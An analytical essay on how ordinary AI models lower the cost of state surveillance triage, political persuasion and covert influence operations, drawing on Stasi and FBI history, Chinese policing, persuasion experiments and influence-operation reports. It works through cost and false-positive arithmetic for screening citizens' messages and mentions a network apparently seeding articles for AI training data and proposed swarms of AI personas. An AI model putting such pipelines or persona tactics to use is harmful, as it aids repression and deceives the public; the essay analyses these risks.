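A government office that sorts permit applications automatically can sort private messages in much the same way. Until recently, governments could collect far more speech and writing than they could read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, dealt with this by using many people. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the archive that holds its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the usual estimate for informers was 174,000 until a historian's count raised it. East Germany had 16 million people, so about one in 57 worked for the Stasi in some way. Among adults, the share was about one in 50 throughout the 1970s and 1980s, according to the history *The Stasi*.

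Some of these people read the post. Stasi-Mediathek describes how officers in postal uniforms sat in secret rooms at 15 sorting offices and filtered all letters by set criteria. From the 1970s, machines increasingly opened and resealed the envelopes, but they couldn't read the letters. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, the Stasi counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members in June 1989, which means it had 36 full-time employees for every member.

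The FBI had the same problem despite having much more money. After the attacks of September 2001, it more than tripled its budget for foreign languages, to nearly $70 million, and by April 2004 it had about 1,200 linguists. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) found that the FBI had left 30% of the audio collected for terrorism and espionage cases since October 2001 unreviewed. The backlog was about 500,000 hours, which would take one person 240 years at 40 hours a week. Hiring a linguist took about 13 months. A later audit found that a quarter of the audio files from 2003 to 2008 had still not been reviewed, according to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*.

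At roughly 12,000 tokens an hour, transcripts of the first backlog would total 6 billion tokens. A model as good as GPT-3 could read them for about $360 at 2024 prices. Turning the speech into text would cost extra, and such a model would miss much that a linguist would notice, such as coded words. But even at a hundred times the price, reading the transcripts would cost $36,000, probably less than a linguist's yearly salary.

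### From a voice message to a suspect

Triage means automatically sorting a large volume of material so that people examine only a small part of it. Suppose a security service wants to find the organisers of an illegal strike. One organiser leaves a colleague a voice message in a minority language, telling him to be at the gate on Thursday and bring the night shift.

Speech recognition software first turns the message into text. It may garble a name or a word spoken over factory noise, but the later steps can still work with "gate" and "Thursday". A translation model then puts the text into the service's own language, which works well for major languages and badly for some small ones. Next, a classifier, which may be a language model given a description of what to look for, scores how likely the message is to concern a strike. The service chooses the score at which the software flags a message.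 A lower cut-off catches more organisers but also flags more unrelated messages, such as those from people meeting friends at a gate.

The service then has to connect the message to a person. A simple database search is enough if the phone company has recorded the owner's identity, but if anyone can buy a phone card without showing identification, a better language model helps little because the number isn't linked to a name. Finally, an officer reads the message and decides what to do.

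Mistakes add up across the four automatic steps. If each step handles 95% of the relevant messages correctly, only about 81% reach the officer.

### Two thousand reviewers or two hundred

Suppose 5 million people each send 20 messages a day, or 100 million in total, and 1,000 of these matter to the security service. An officer can review 500 messages a day. Reading everything would therefore take 200,000 officers, more than twice the Stasi's full-time staff.

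Suppose a triage system catches 90% of the messages that matter but also flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 relevant messages and about 1 million others, so only 0.09% of the flagged messages matter, and the service needs about 2,000 officers to review them. If the false positive rate is 0.1% instead, the system flags about 101,000 messages, of which 0.9% matter, and about 200 officers are enough.

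In general, if a share b of all messages matters, and the system catches a share r of those with a false positive rate f, the share of flagged messages that matter is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Here b is only one in 100,000, so the workload depends almost entirely on f.

The poor system already does the work of 198,000 of the 200,000 officers. The better one does the work of another 1,800, which may not be worth much where wages are low. *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), examined 100 job advertisements and found that Chinese companies most often offer online content reviewers 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At the midpoint of $630 a month, 1,800 reviewers cost about $13.6 million a year.

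Suppose the service could get the lower error rate by using Fable 5.2 on every message. At 100 tokens per message and $8 per million tokens, it would pay about $29 million a year, twice what it saved. It would do better to sort everything with a cheap model and send only the million messages flagged each day to Fable 5.2. This second pass would cost about $290,000 a year, and a good open-weight model might also be adequate for it.

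Fewer false alarms also help the officers concentrate. With a 1% false positive rate, each officer sees about one relevant message every two days among 1,000 irrelevant ones, and may well stop reading carefully. With a 0.1% rate, each officer sees four or five relevant messages a day.

### Finding the right people or frightening everyone

A service usually cares more about people than about single messages, which makes weak models more useful. A system that catches only 20% of relevant messages has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 20 such messages from the same organiser, assuming each miss is independent. If the organiser uses a code that the model can't decode, it may miss all 20.

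False alarms accumulate too. If 1% of harmless messages set off an alarm, someone who sends 20 a day has an 18% chance of setting one off on any given day, and almost everyone will do so within a month. The resulting list is little help to a service that needs to find a few plotters quickly, but it gives a service that wants an excuse to question people one for almost anyone it likes.

Some authorities care little about false alarms, as China's government has shown in Xinjiang. Police there used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which Uyghurs were suspicious. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, but police had orders to follow the software unquestioningly. A more accurate system would have spared some innocent people, but the authorities evidently didn't value that enough to let police use their own judgement.

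Even a government that wants to intimidate people needs some accuracy, because fear makes people obey only if obeying makes them safer. The poor system in the example is 90 times as likely to flag a relevant message as a harmless one. People who know that have a strong reason to keep quiet, so a government that relies on fear gains little from a better model.

### What governments already use

In Chinese online censorship, AI sorts content first and people decide the difficult cases. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell their censorship software to smaller companies, which makes it cheap to obey the law. Ryan and colleagues found that companies still recruit people to recognise satire, coded speech and newly sensitive topics. These reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them.

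Companies also still look for reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan. As of 2025, DeepSeek and most other commercial models were not good enough to monitor these languages, which is why the Chinese state is backing specialised models.

Local police in China can use any AI model that is available to download. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. By February, Hangzhou had added it to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city. The same month, police in Weiyuan, a county in the inland province of Gansu, announced a system that used DeepSeek and could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. A county police force thus had a nearly state-of-the-art model within weeks of its release, without needing a frontier developer's permission. But such announcements don't show that the model was useful, and Ryan and colleagues consider these uses of generative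 AI to be at an early stage.

OpenAI's investigations suggest that people who build surveillance tools use frontier models for some of the work and open-weight models for the monitoring. In February 2025, the company described an operation that claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the operation used OpenAI's models to fix code and write sales material. IT Brew (2025) reports a similar case from October, in which a user wanted project plans for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a third case, in which users also asked for help designing such systems.

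The most detailed case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on operations against dissidents. The reports described using AI for monitoring and profiling, mainly with open-weight models on local machines. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 (a language model from 2024) and YOLOv8 (a 2023 program that finds objects in images). OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Another report mentioned 300 operators in that province alone, so the work still took many people.

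Face recognition became good enough earlier than language models did. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the share of searches that failed to find another photo of the same person fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. Those tests mostly used clear photos, which are easier to match than pictures from street cameras. NIST also found in 2019 that many programs wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some Chinese programs did well on East Asian faces.

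A larger database also produces more false matches. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system in 2018 to cover at least 30 million people. If such a system confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, each search will return about 30 wrong people. That is fine if a detective has other evidence to narrow the list, but dangerous if police simply arrest the top match.

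### Does face recognition prevent unrest?

Beraja and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (the level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

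A growing city might have more protests and more police spending for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore made a second estimate using only the part of unrest that the weather explains, such as the effect of a thunderstorm on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases nearly doubled.

They used the weather again to see whether the purchases worked. Weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more face recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't have this effect, so the result probably isn't just due to some prefectures being richer or more modern. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, so software much worse than today's was already good enough to reduce unrest. Some people may have stayed at home because they saw the cameras,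 however accurate the software was. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The contracts also helped the companies, perhaps partly by giving them government data. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company produced about 49% more software products. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) studied where such exports go and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China sold the most (250), followed by the United States (215). On average, a strong democracy made about twice as many deals as an autocracy or weak democracy. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their trade in other advanced technologies would predict, especially from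 China, and especially in years of unrest. Their imports of other advanced technologies from China did not rise in those years.

These figures come largely from companies' announcements, so they leave out secret sales, and a deal for a whole city counts the same as a small one. The purchases also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but a government that is tightening its control might buy cameras even if it would succeed without them. Still, the buyers didn't need an AI industry of their own. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, an earlier version published by Brookings, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China if they lacked domestic AI investment.

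Laos bought a "Safe City" system from the Chinese company Huawei in 2015. In March 2021, weeks after the army seized power in Myanmar, Reuters reported that the country's deployment of AI surveillance had raised fears of a "digital dictatorship". In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. If so, those two governments had the equipment but still needed people who knew how to use it.

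### The people who could refuse

A ruler who uses 280,000 people to watch the rest of the population has to worry that one of them may warn a neighbour, lose a file or talk to a journalist. Adequate AI could remove much of this restraint on the ruler by letting a small staff do the watching, because a small staff is easier to select for loyalty.

Suppose one surveillance officer in 1,000 leaks something important each year. A government with 200,000 officers can expect 200 leaks a year. With 2,000 officers, the chance of at least one leak is 86%, and with 200 it is 18%. If a government wants to keep its surveillance secret, a more accurate model that lets it employ fewer officers is therefore worth more than the wages it saves.

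However, each remaining person may know more. A Stasi informer could expose what he knew about his neighbours, but an engineer who maintains a national triage system might be able to copy the whole list of targets. In 2013 a single contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed much of the American surveillance system.

Some evidence suggests that AI replaces people in this work. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese security agencies that bought more face recognition later hired fewer police, and that a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. AI can also make it harder for the remaining officials to refuse. Shanghai's prosecutors use a system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. According to Ryan and colleagues, a prosecutor who prefers probation when the system recommends prison has to explain why and submit a form for approval. A prosecutor who used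 to drop weak cases quietly now leaves a record each time.

This may change little in China, where courts acquitted only 418 defendants in 2024. It would matter more in a country where prosecutors and judges often go against the government's wishes.

Arrests, trials and prisons still need people, however good the AI is. In 2020, Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive on the street, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, but they had to be nearby and willing to act. If the triage system in the earlier example leads to 900 arrests a day, and each takes four officers half a day, the government needs 1,800 officers for the arrests alone. It also needs guards and prison space. The East German government fell despite its knowledge of the opposition. In October 1989, its security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 people march.

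Milder punishments take fewer people to carry out. Tencent's moderation software gives users risk scores and increases the penalties for repeated violations. A town in Shanghai ordered a system to automatically enforce rules against illegal parking and street vending. A government could also freeze bank accounts or block train tickets without sending an officer. Officials will probably lose the ability to refuse orders first for penalties like these and last for violence.

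### When a supplier refuses

AI companies can also refuse to assist with surveillance. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

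If an American agency wanted to sort citizens' messages, Anthropic's refusal would hardly stop it. The agency could rent a model from another company or download one, and if that model had a somewhat higher false positive rate, the agency would only need more reviewers. Refusal might matter more for long, complicated tasks where frontier models are still noticeably better, such as investigating one person by combining years of purchases, travel and messages.

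In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the model refused this request too. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Because the user wanted ChatGPT's help with the writing, OpenAI learned about this campaign and many others, and published what it found. Nobody outside would have seen those reports if the user had edited them with a downloaded model.

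In the Pentagon case, the majority of the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An agency that takes this argument seriously has a reason to prefer open-weight models. It can also run them without the developer seeing what it does. A law against mass surveillance would apply whichever model the agency chose, provided courts and inspectors could find out what the agency was doing.

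## Does propaganda need the best models?

The campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Like any propaganda campaign, it needed text that could pass for a competent writer's, arguments that would change some people's minds, and an audience. Cheap models have written well enough for this for several years. Better ones can still be somewhat more persuasive, at least in long conversations. But most of the campaigns that researchers have exposed got little attention, and a better model does little to change that.

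### Articles and posts

GPT-3 could already write propaganda nearly as persuasive as propaganda from real covert campaigns. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 about six claims from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement with a claim was 24.4% among people who hadn't read an article about it, 43.5% among those who had read an article by GPT-3, and 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda.

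With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and without them agreement was 45.6%, not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda. With better instructions and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. Some of that increase was probably luck, because the researchers chose the best articles by how well they had done in the survey.

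However, the original propaganda was not very good, and only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. Most people had also probably never thought about who had promised to pay for the wall, and it is easier to give someone a new belief than to change one they already hold.

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) chose harder topics and compared many more models. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues, such as immigration and health care, and tested the messages in a survey of 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

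Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore helped as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, which costs far more. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, wrote messages about as persuasive as those written by people or by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best models at the time.

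The reason larger models were more persuasive is better evidence of a ceiling than the logarithmic curve, which keeps rising. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model a score out of three for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that scored two or less persuaded nobody. After they controlled for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Message length, readability and emotional or moral language didn't reliably predict persuasiveness.

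The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so a better model could add nothing if only those qualities mattered. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they hadn't trained any of the models to persuade. Such training might have raised the ceiling. Still, writing a single persuasive message looks like a threshold-limited task, and small open-weight models had reached its ceiling by 2024.

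### Conversations

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

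*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had many more participants, so they could measure such differences more precisely. They found that information about a person's views, age and politics made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive. A government with detailed files on its citizens may therefore gain little from using them to tailor propaganda.

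Larger models were more persuasive in conversation, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size and had different post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves). If the 1.59-point trend held, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get that improvement from size alone. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and Grok 3 by 9.1, even though Grok 3 probably used about 12 times as much compute.

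Post-training for persuasion could help either large or small actors. Companies keep their post-training methods secret, so a company that finds a very persuasive method could have an advantage that others can't buy. But training for persuasion also raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same training added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' models.

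The small model had help from a version of GPT-4o, which chose the most promising of several replies. That version had been trained on 56,283 earlier conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. Such data is much harder to get than the small model, which anyone can download. Few groups have it, and in their later work the researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

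### Leading models against advertisements and champions

Newer experiments suggest that the choice of model still matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, a conversation with AI raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words, so people spent more time with the AI, in addition to its format being better.

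The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people on its side by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures measure how many people changed sides, so they can't be compared with the average shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. General ability was a poor guide to persuasiveness. Grok 4 came last, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge.

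The instructions mattered as much as the model. One set made Claude slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5. When each model had the instructions that suited it better, both reached about 20 points. A campaign that tests its instructions carefully might therefore do as well as a rival that pays for a better model and uses it badly. Chen and colleagues didn't test any small open-weight models, so we can't tell from their results how far behind a cheap model would be.

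*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2.

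The AI was also better at raising money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years.

### Is the advantage eloquence or volume?

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage disappeared. It then did exactly as well as debaters who had practised against it and studied its replies to their own past conversations.

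With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People still found it fairly pleasant to talk to, but they thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

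This suggests that the AI won mainly by writing more. But eloquence still mattered, because at equal length the AI had to argue as well as people with nearly nine years of competitive experience. The limits also changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show whether people were moved by the facts, the number of points or having less time to think of objections. Chen and colleagues found that conversations in which the AI cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but this finding is also uncertain because they didn't assign these strategies at random.

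If the advantage comes mainly from volume, a cheap model should have most of it too. A desktop computer that writes 20 tokens a second needs about 20 seconds for a 300-word message, while the debaters took nearly five times as long to write far less. A better model may know more relevant facts or choose them more skilfully, but no human opponent can write as fast as either model. People could also produce some of this volume without AI by pasting in prepared arguments, but the experiment didn't allow that.

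However, Hackenburg and colleagues used only leading models in these contests. Their 2025 study gives the best indication of how a small model would have done. In that study, the specially trained Llama model moved opinion by about 9 points. The elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points a year later, although the issues and the comparison groups were different.

When two campaigns compete for the same voters, persuasion becomes a positional task, and a small difference between their models could matter in a close election. But most of the persuasive effect fades. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation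 about four and a half months later. A tenfold larger model adds 1.59 points, and if that gain fades at the same rate as the AI's political effect, only about 0.2 would remain. To keep its advantage, a campaign would have to bring people back for more conversations.

All these experiments also paid their participants. The conversations with the debaters and the AI typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would discuss immigration with a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid.

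### A Russian news site adopts AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from outlets such as the Russian broadcaster RT and replaced the name of the source with its own. Then it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles. The change is easy to date because some articles still contained notes from the model.

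In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after it switched to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI as in its busier months without it. It also used a wider range of sources, because the model could translate Russian articles and add a political slant to ordinary news reports. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

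The researchers' main measure of breadth rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It averages how widely each article spreads across topics, so it doesn't directly show that the site as a whole covered more subjects. The wider range of sources is better evidence of that.

To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site started using AI and ten from after. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, and the articles written with AI were not significantly less persuasive. The operators may also have made other changes, so AI might not explain the whole increase in output. But a model from 2020 was evidently good enough to help them publish far more without making the site less credible to readers.

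DC Weekly used these ordinary articles mainly to look real, so that it could pass off more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story's false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The operators needed a lot of inexpensive text for the background articles, but the yacht story depended on a good invention and on well-known people willing to pass it on.

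### Nine campaigns with few readers

Most campaigns have had less success. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the social media analysis company Graphika, examined nine operations that used AI. Four were linked to Russia, four to China, and one promoted India. AI helped them publish more and faster, but much of the material was poor, with bad grammar, stiff artificial newsreaders and celebrity voices that sounded wrong. One Russian operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts got very little engagement.

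Better models were cheap by then, so these operators could easily have avoided bad grammar. Perhaps they didn't think better writing would get them more readers. Some may also have had little reason to care about quality. One group of accounts supported both sides of the same disputes, which suggests that a company was running them for several clients. A client that can't measure influence may pay by the number of posts.

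AI propaganda may be stronger than the report makes it look, for two reasons. Researchers are most likely to find careless operations, because mistakes give them away. Engagement can also be a poor measure of reach, since most people who watch a video don't comment on it. A Chinese-linked network of YouTube channels called Shadow Play had 120 million views but few genuine comments. Some of those views may have been fake, but even a small share of 120 million would be a large audience. The French agency that monitors foreign interference judged that CopyCop had already achieved very high visibility.

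### More careful campaigns in 2026

Some operators now seem to favor quality over quantity. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes thousands of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X that halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. The share of posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six, probably with AI translation.

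This didn't bring most of them an audience. The typical account still received only one engagement, such as a like or a share, for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, which had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 engagements per post, though some of those engagements came from other fake accounts.

In 2026, 72% of the posts from these successful accounts contained original material, compared with 10% for all accounts. Original posts may have attracted followers, or the operators may have given their best material to accounts that already had followers. But if good material were enough, more of the other accounts should have gained an audience once AI made it cheap to produce. Two Six Technologies left out accounts that completely hide their support for Russia or China, and those may be the most skilful.

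An operation can use the audience of an existing outlet instead of building its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation with a fake think tank and an Iranian one with invented journalists. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the Iranian operators tried to place almost 100 stories by seven such journalists in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked on the DC Weekly study, said the articles "looked and felt and read authentic".

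The quality of the writing mattered here because an editor had to accept the articles. But once an article is good enough to publish, better prose helps the operation very little. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT, but a good open-weight model could probably have written similar articles.

Other campaigns join an argument that people are already having. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans already held this view, so the operators didn't need very persuasive arguments. That would also make it hard to show that they had changed anyone's mind.

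Better models may help more with planning. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's warning that AI can help foreign actors plan their operations and identify audiences. Choosing whom to address and adjusting a campaign over several months is a longer and less predictable task than writing a post, so it is more likely to benefit from a frontier model. However, the Takaichi campaign apparently managed without ChatGPT.

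### When a chatbot repeats the story

Chatbots can spread propaganda to people it would not otherwise reach. On 20 October 2026, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. Someone who would ignore a claim from an unknown account on X might believe it when a search tool presents it as an answer.

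Some operations already seem to write mainly for machines. A pro-Russian network called Pravda publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. Analysts suspect that it wants AI developers to collect the articles as training data. If so, the writing doesn't need to impress human readers.

In both cases, the outcome depends on how well the chatbot judges its sources, and therefore on the company that runs it. A better model helps if it recognises that a claim comes from a single unreliable video, so the best models may matter more for resisting this kind of propaganda than for producing it.

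### Thousands of invented people

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could remove the need for a ready-made audience. They describe "swarms" in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas, each with its own identity and memory. The personas join online communities and talk to their members. The personas work towards a shared goal but write differently, so they don't look like copies.

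They think the danger comes less from any single argument than from apparent agreement. People judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think. If a hundred apparently independent members of a parents' forum say that an election official is corrupt, other members may start to believe it, or at least stop objecting. Personas could also drive a journalist or politician out of public life with constant abuse, which wouldn't require persuading anyone.

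Past human-run campaigns give some reason for doubt. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to influence Americans. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result, but argue that people were too slow and expensive to run such an operation well and that AI could remove these limits. But if the main problem was that few people followed the accounts, faster writing would not have solved it. AI personas would still have to win followers or get accepted into communities, and nobody has shown that they can do this on a large scale.

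An experiment with an older model, GPT-3.5, found only weak support for the idea of false agreement. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 1,200 people posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that an election was stolen and one about the pandemic. Some saw the same message repeated word for word, others saw GPT-3.5's paraphrases of it, and a control group saw unrelated posts.

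The paraphrased posts slightly strengthened people's impression that others believed the campaign's broader story. Exact copies had no significant effect, but the difference between copies and paraphrases wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that AI made repetition more effective. Neither kind of post significantly increased belief overall. But people saw the posts only once and had no conversations with the accounts behind them. An AI persona that has chatted with someone about football for six months might have much more influence.

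A better model may help propagandists most in running such a persona. Suppose the persona writes 20 messages a day for a year, or 7,300 in total. If a cheaper model makes a mistake that exposes the persona, such as giving a different home town, in one message in 1,000, the persona has less than a 0.1% chance of lasting the year. If a frontier model makes such a mistake in only one message in 10,000, the chance is 48%. Real personas would probably last longer with either model, because readers often overlook mistakes.

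Schroeder and colleagues say their warning is about what could happen. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that uses AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them. But as of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not seen convincing evidence of a campaign that sophisticated in use. Two Six Technologies found no large increase in the number of covert accounts on X up to 2026 and concluded that their operators weren't widely using AI agents to create new ones. The operators may lack the skill, or X may be good at stopping them. Good personas would also be harder to find than careless spam, so not finding them is weaker evidence that they don't exist.

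### Who already has an audience

When anyone can produce competent text, readers have more to choose from and no more time to read it. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people and ranking algorithms may then rely more on follower counts, verified accounts and existing fame. If they are right, easily produced propaganda could increase the influence of politicians, celebrities and large media companies. An unknown activist can use the same AI as a party leader with 5 million followers, but still has to find readers.

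Some small groups would gain too, if they already know who to talk to. A local charity with a list of past donors could afford a chatbot as persuasive as the one that beat the professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour in the experiment. The charity would still have to get those donors to start a conversation.

AI companies don't have that problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They warn that whoever controls the models could influence public debate by deciding which positions they will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. A company that did this would risk losing users who noticed. But it could hold more long political conversations than any foreign propagandist, and its model wouldn't have to be the most persuasive available.

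## What can journalists, NGOs and small states find out with ordinary AI?

Investigators need evidence, and a lot of it is now within anyone's reach. Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from material that is public or for sale, such as satellite images, ships' radio signals, videos and leaked files. ("Open source" here is unrelated to open-weight models.) Bellingcat, a group of investigators founded in 2014, became known for this when it used photos and videos from social media to trace the missile launcher that shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine to a Russian brigade.

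Suppose a human rights group collects 2,000 videos from a war and wants to know whether an army has shelled clinics. AI can transcribe and translate the speech, pick out the videos that show damaged buildings, and suggest filming locations. If a person needs 15 minutes to watch and log each video, this saves up to 500 hours. The group still has to find out whether each building was a clinic, whether the damage is from this war, and who fired. It also has to decide whether publishing a video would endanger the person who filmed it. People reviewing the AI's selection will notice videos that don't belong, but they may never see relevant ones it left out.

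AI is less useful for working out when a photo was taken than where. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes an experiment in which models identified the location more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. A model that got the location wrong often got the rest wrong too, because it built on its first mistake.

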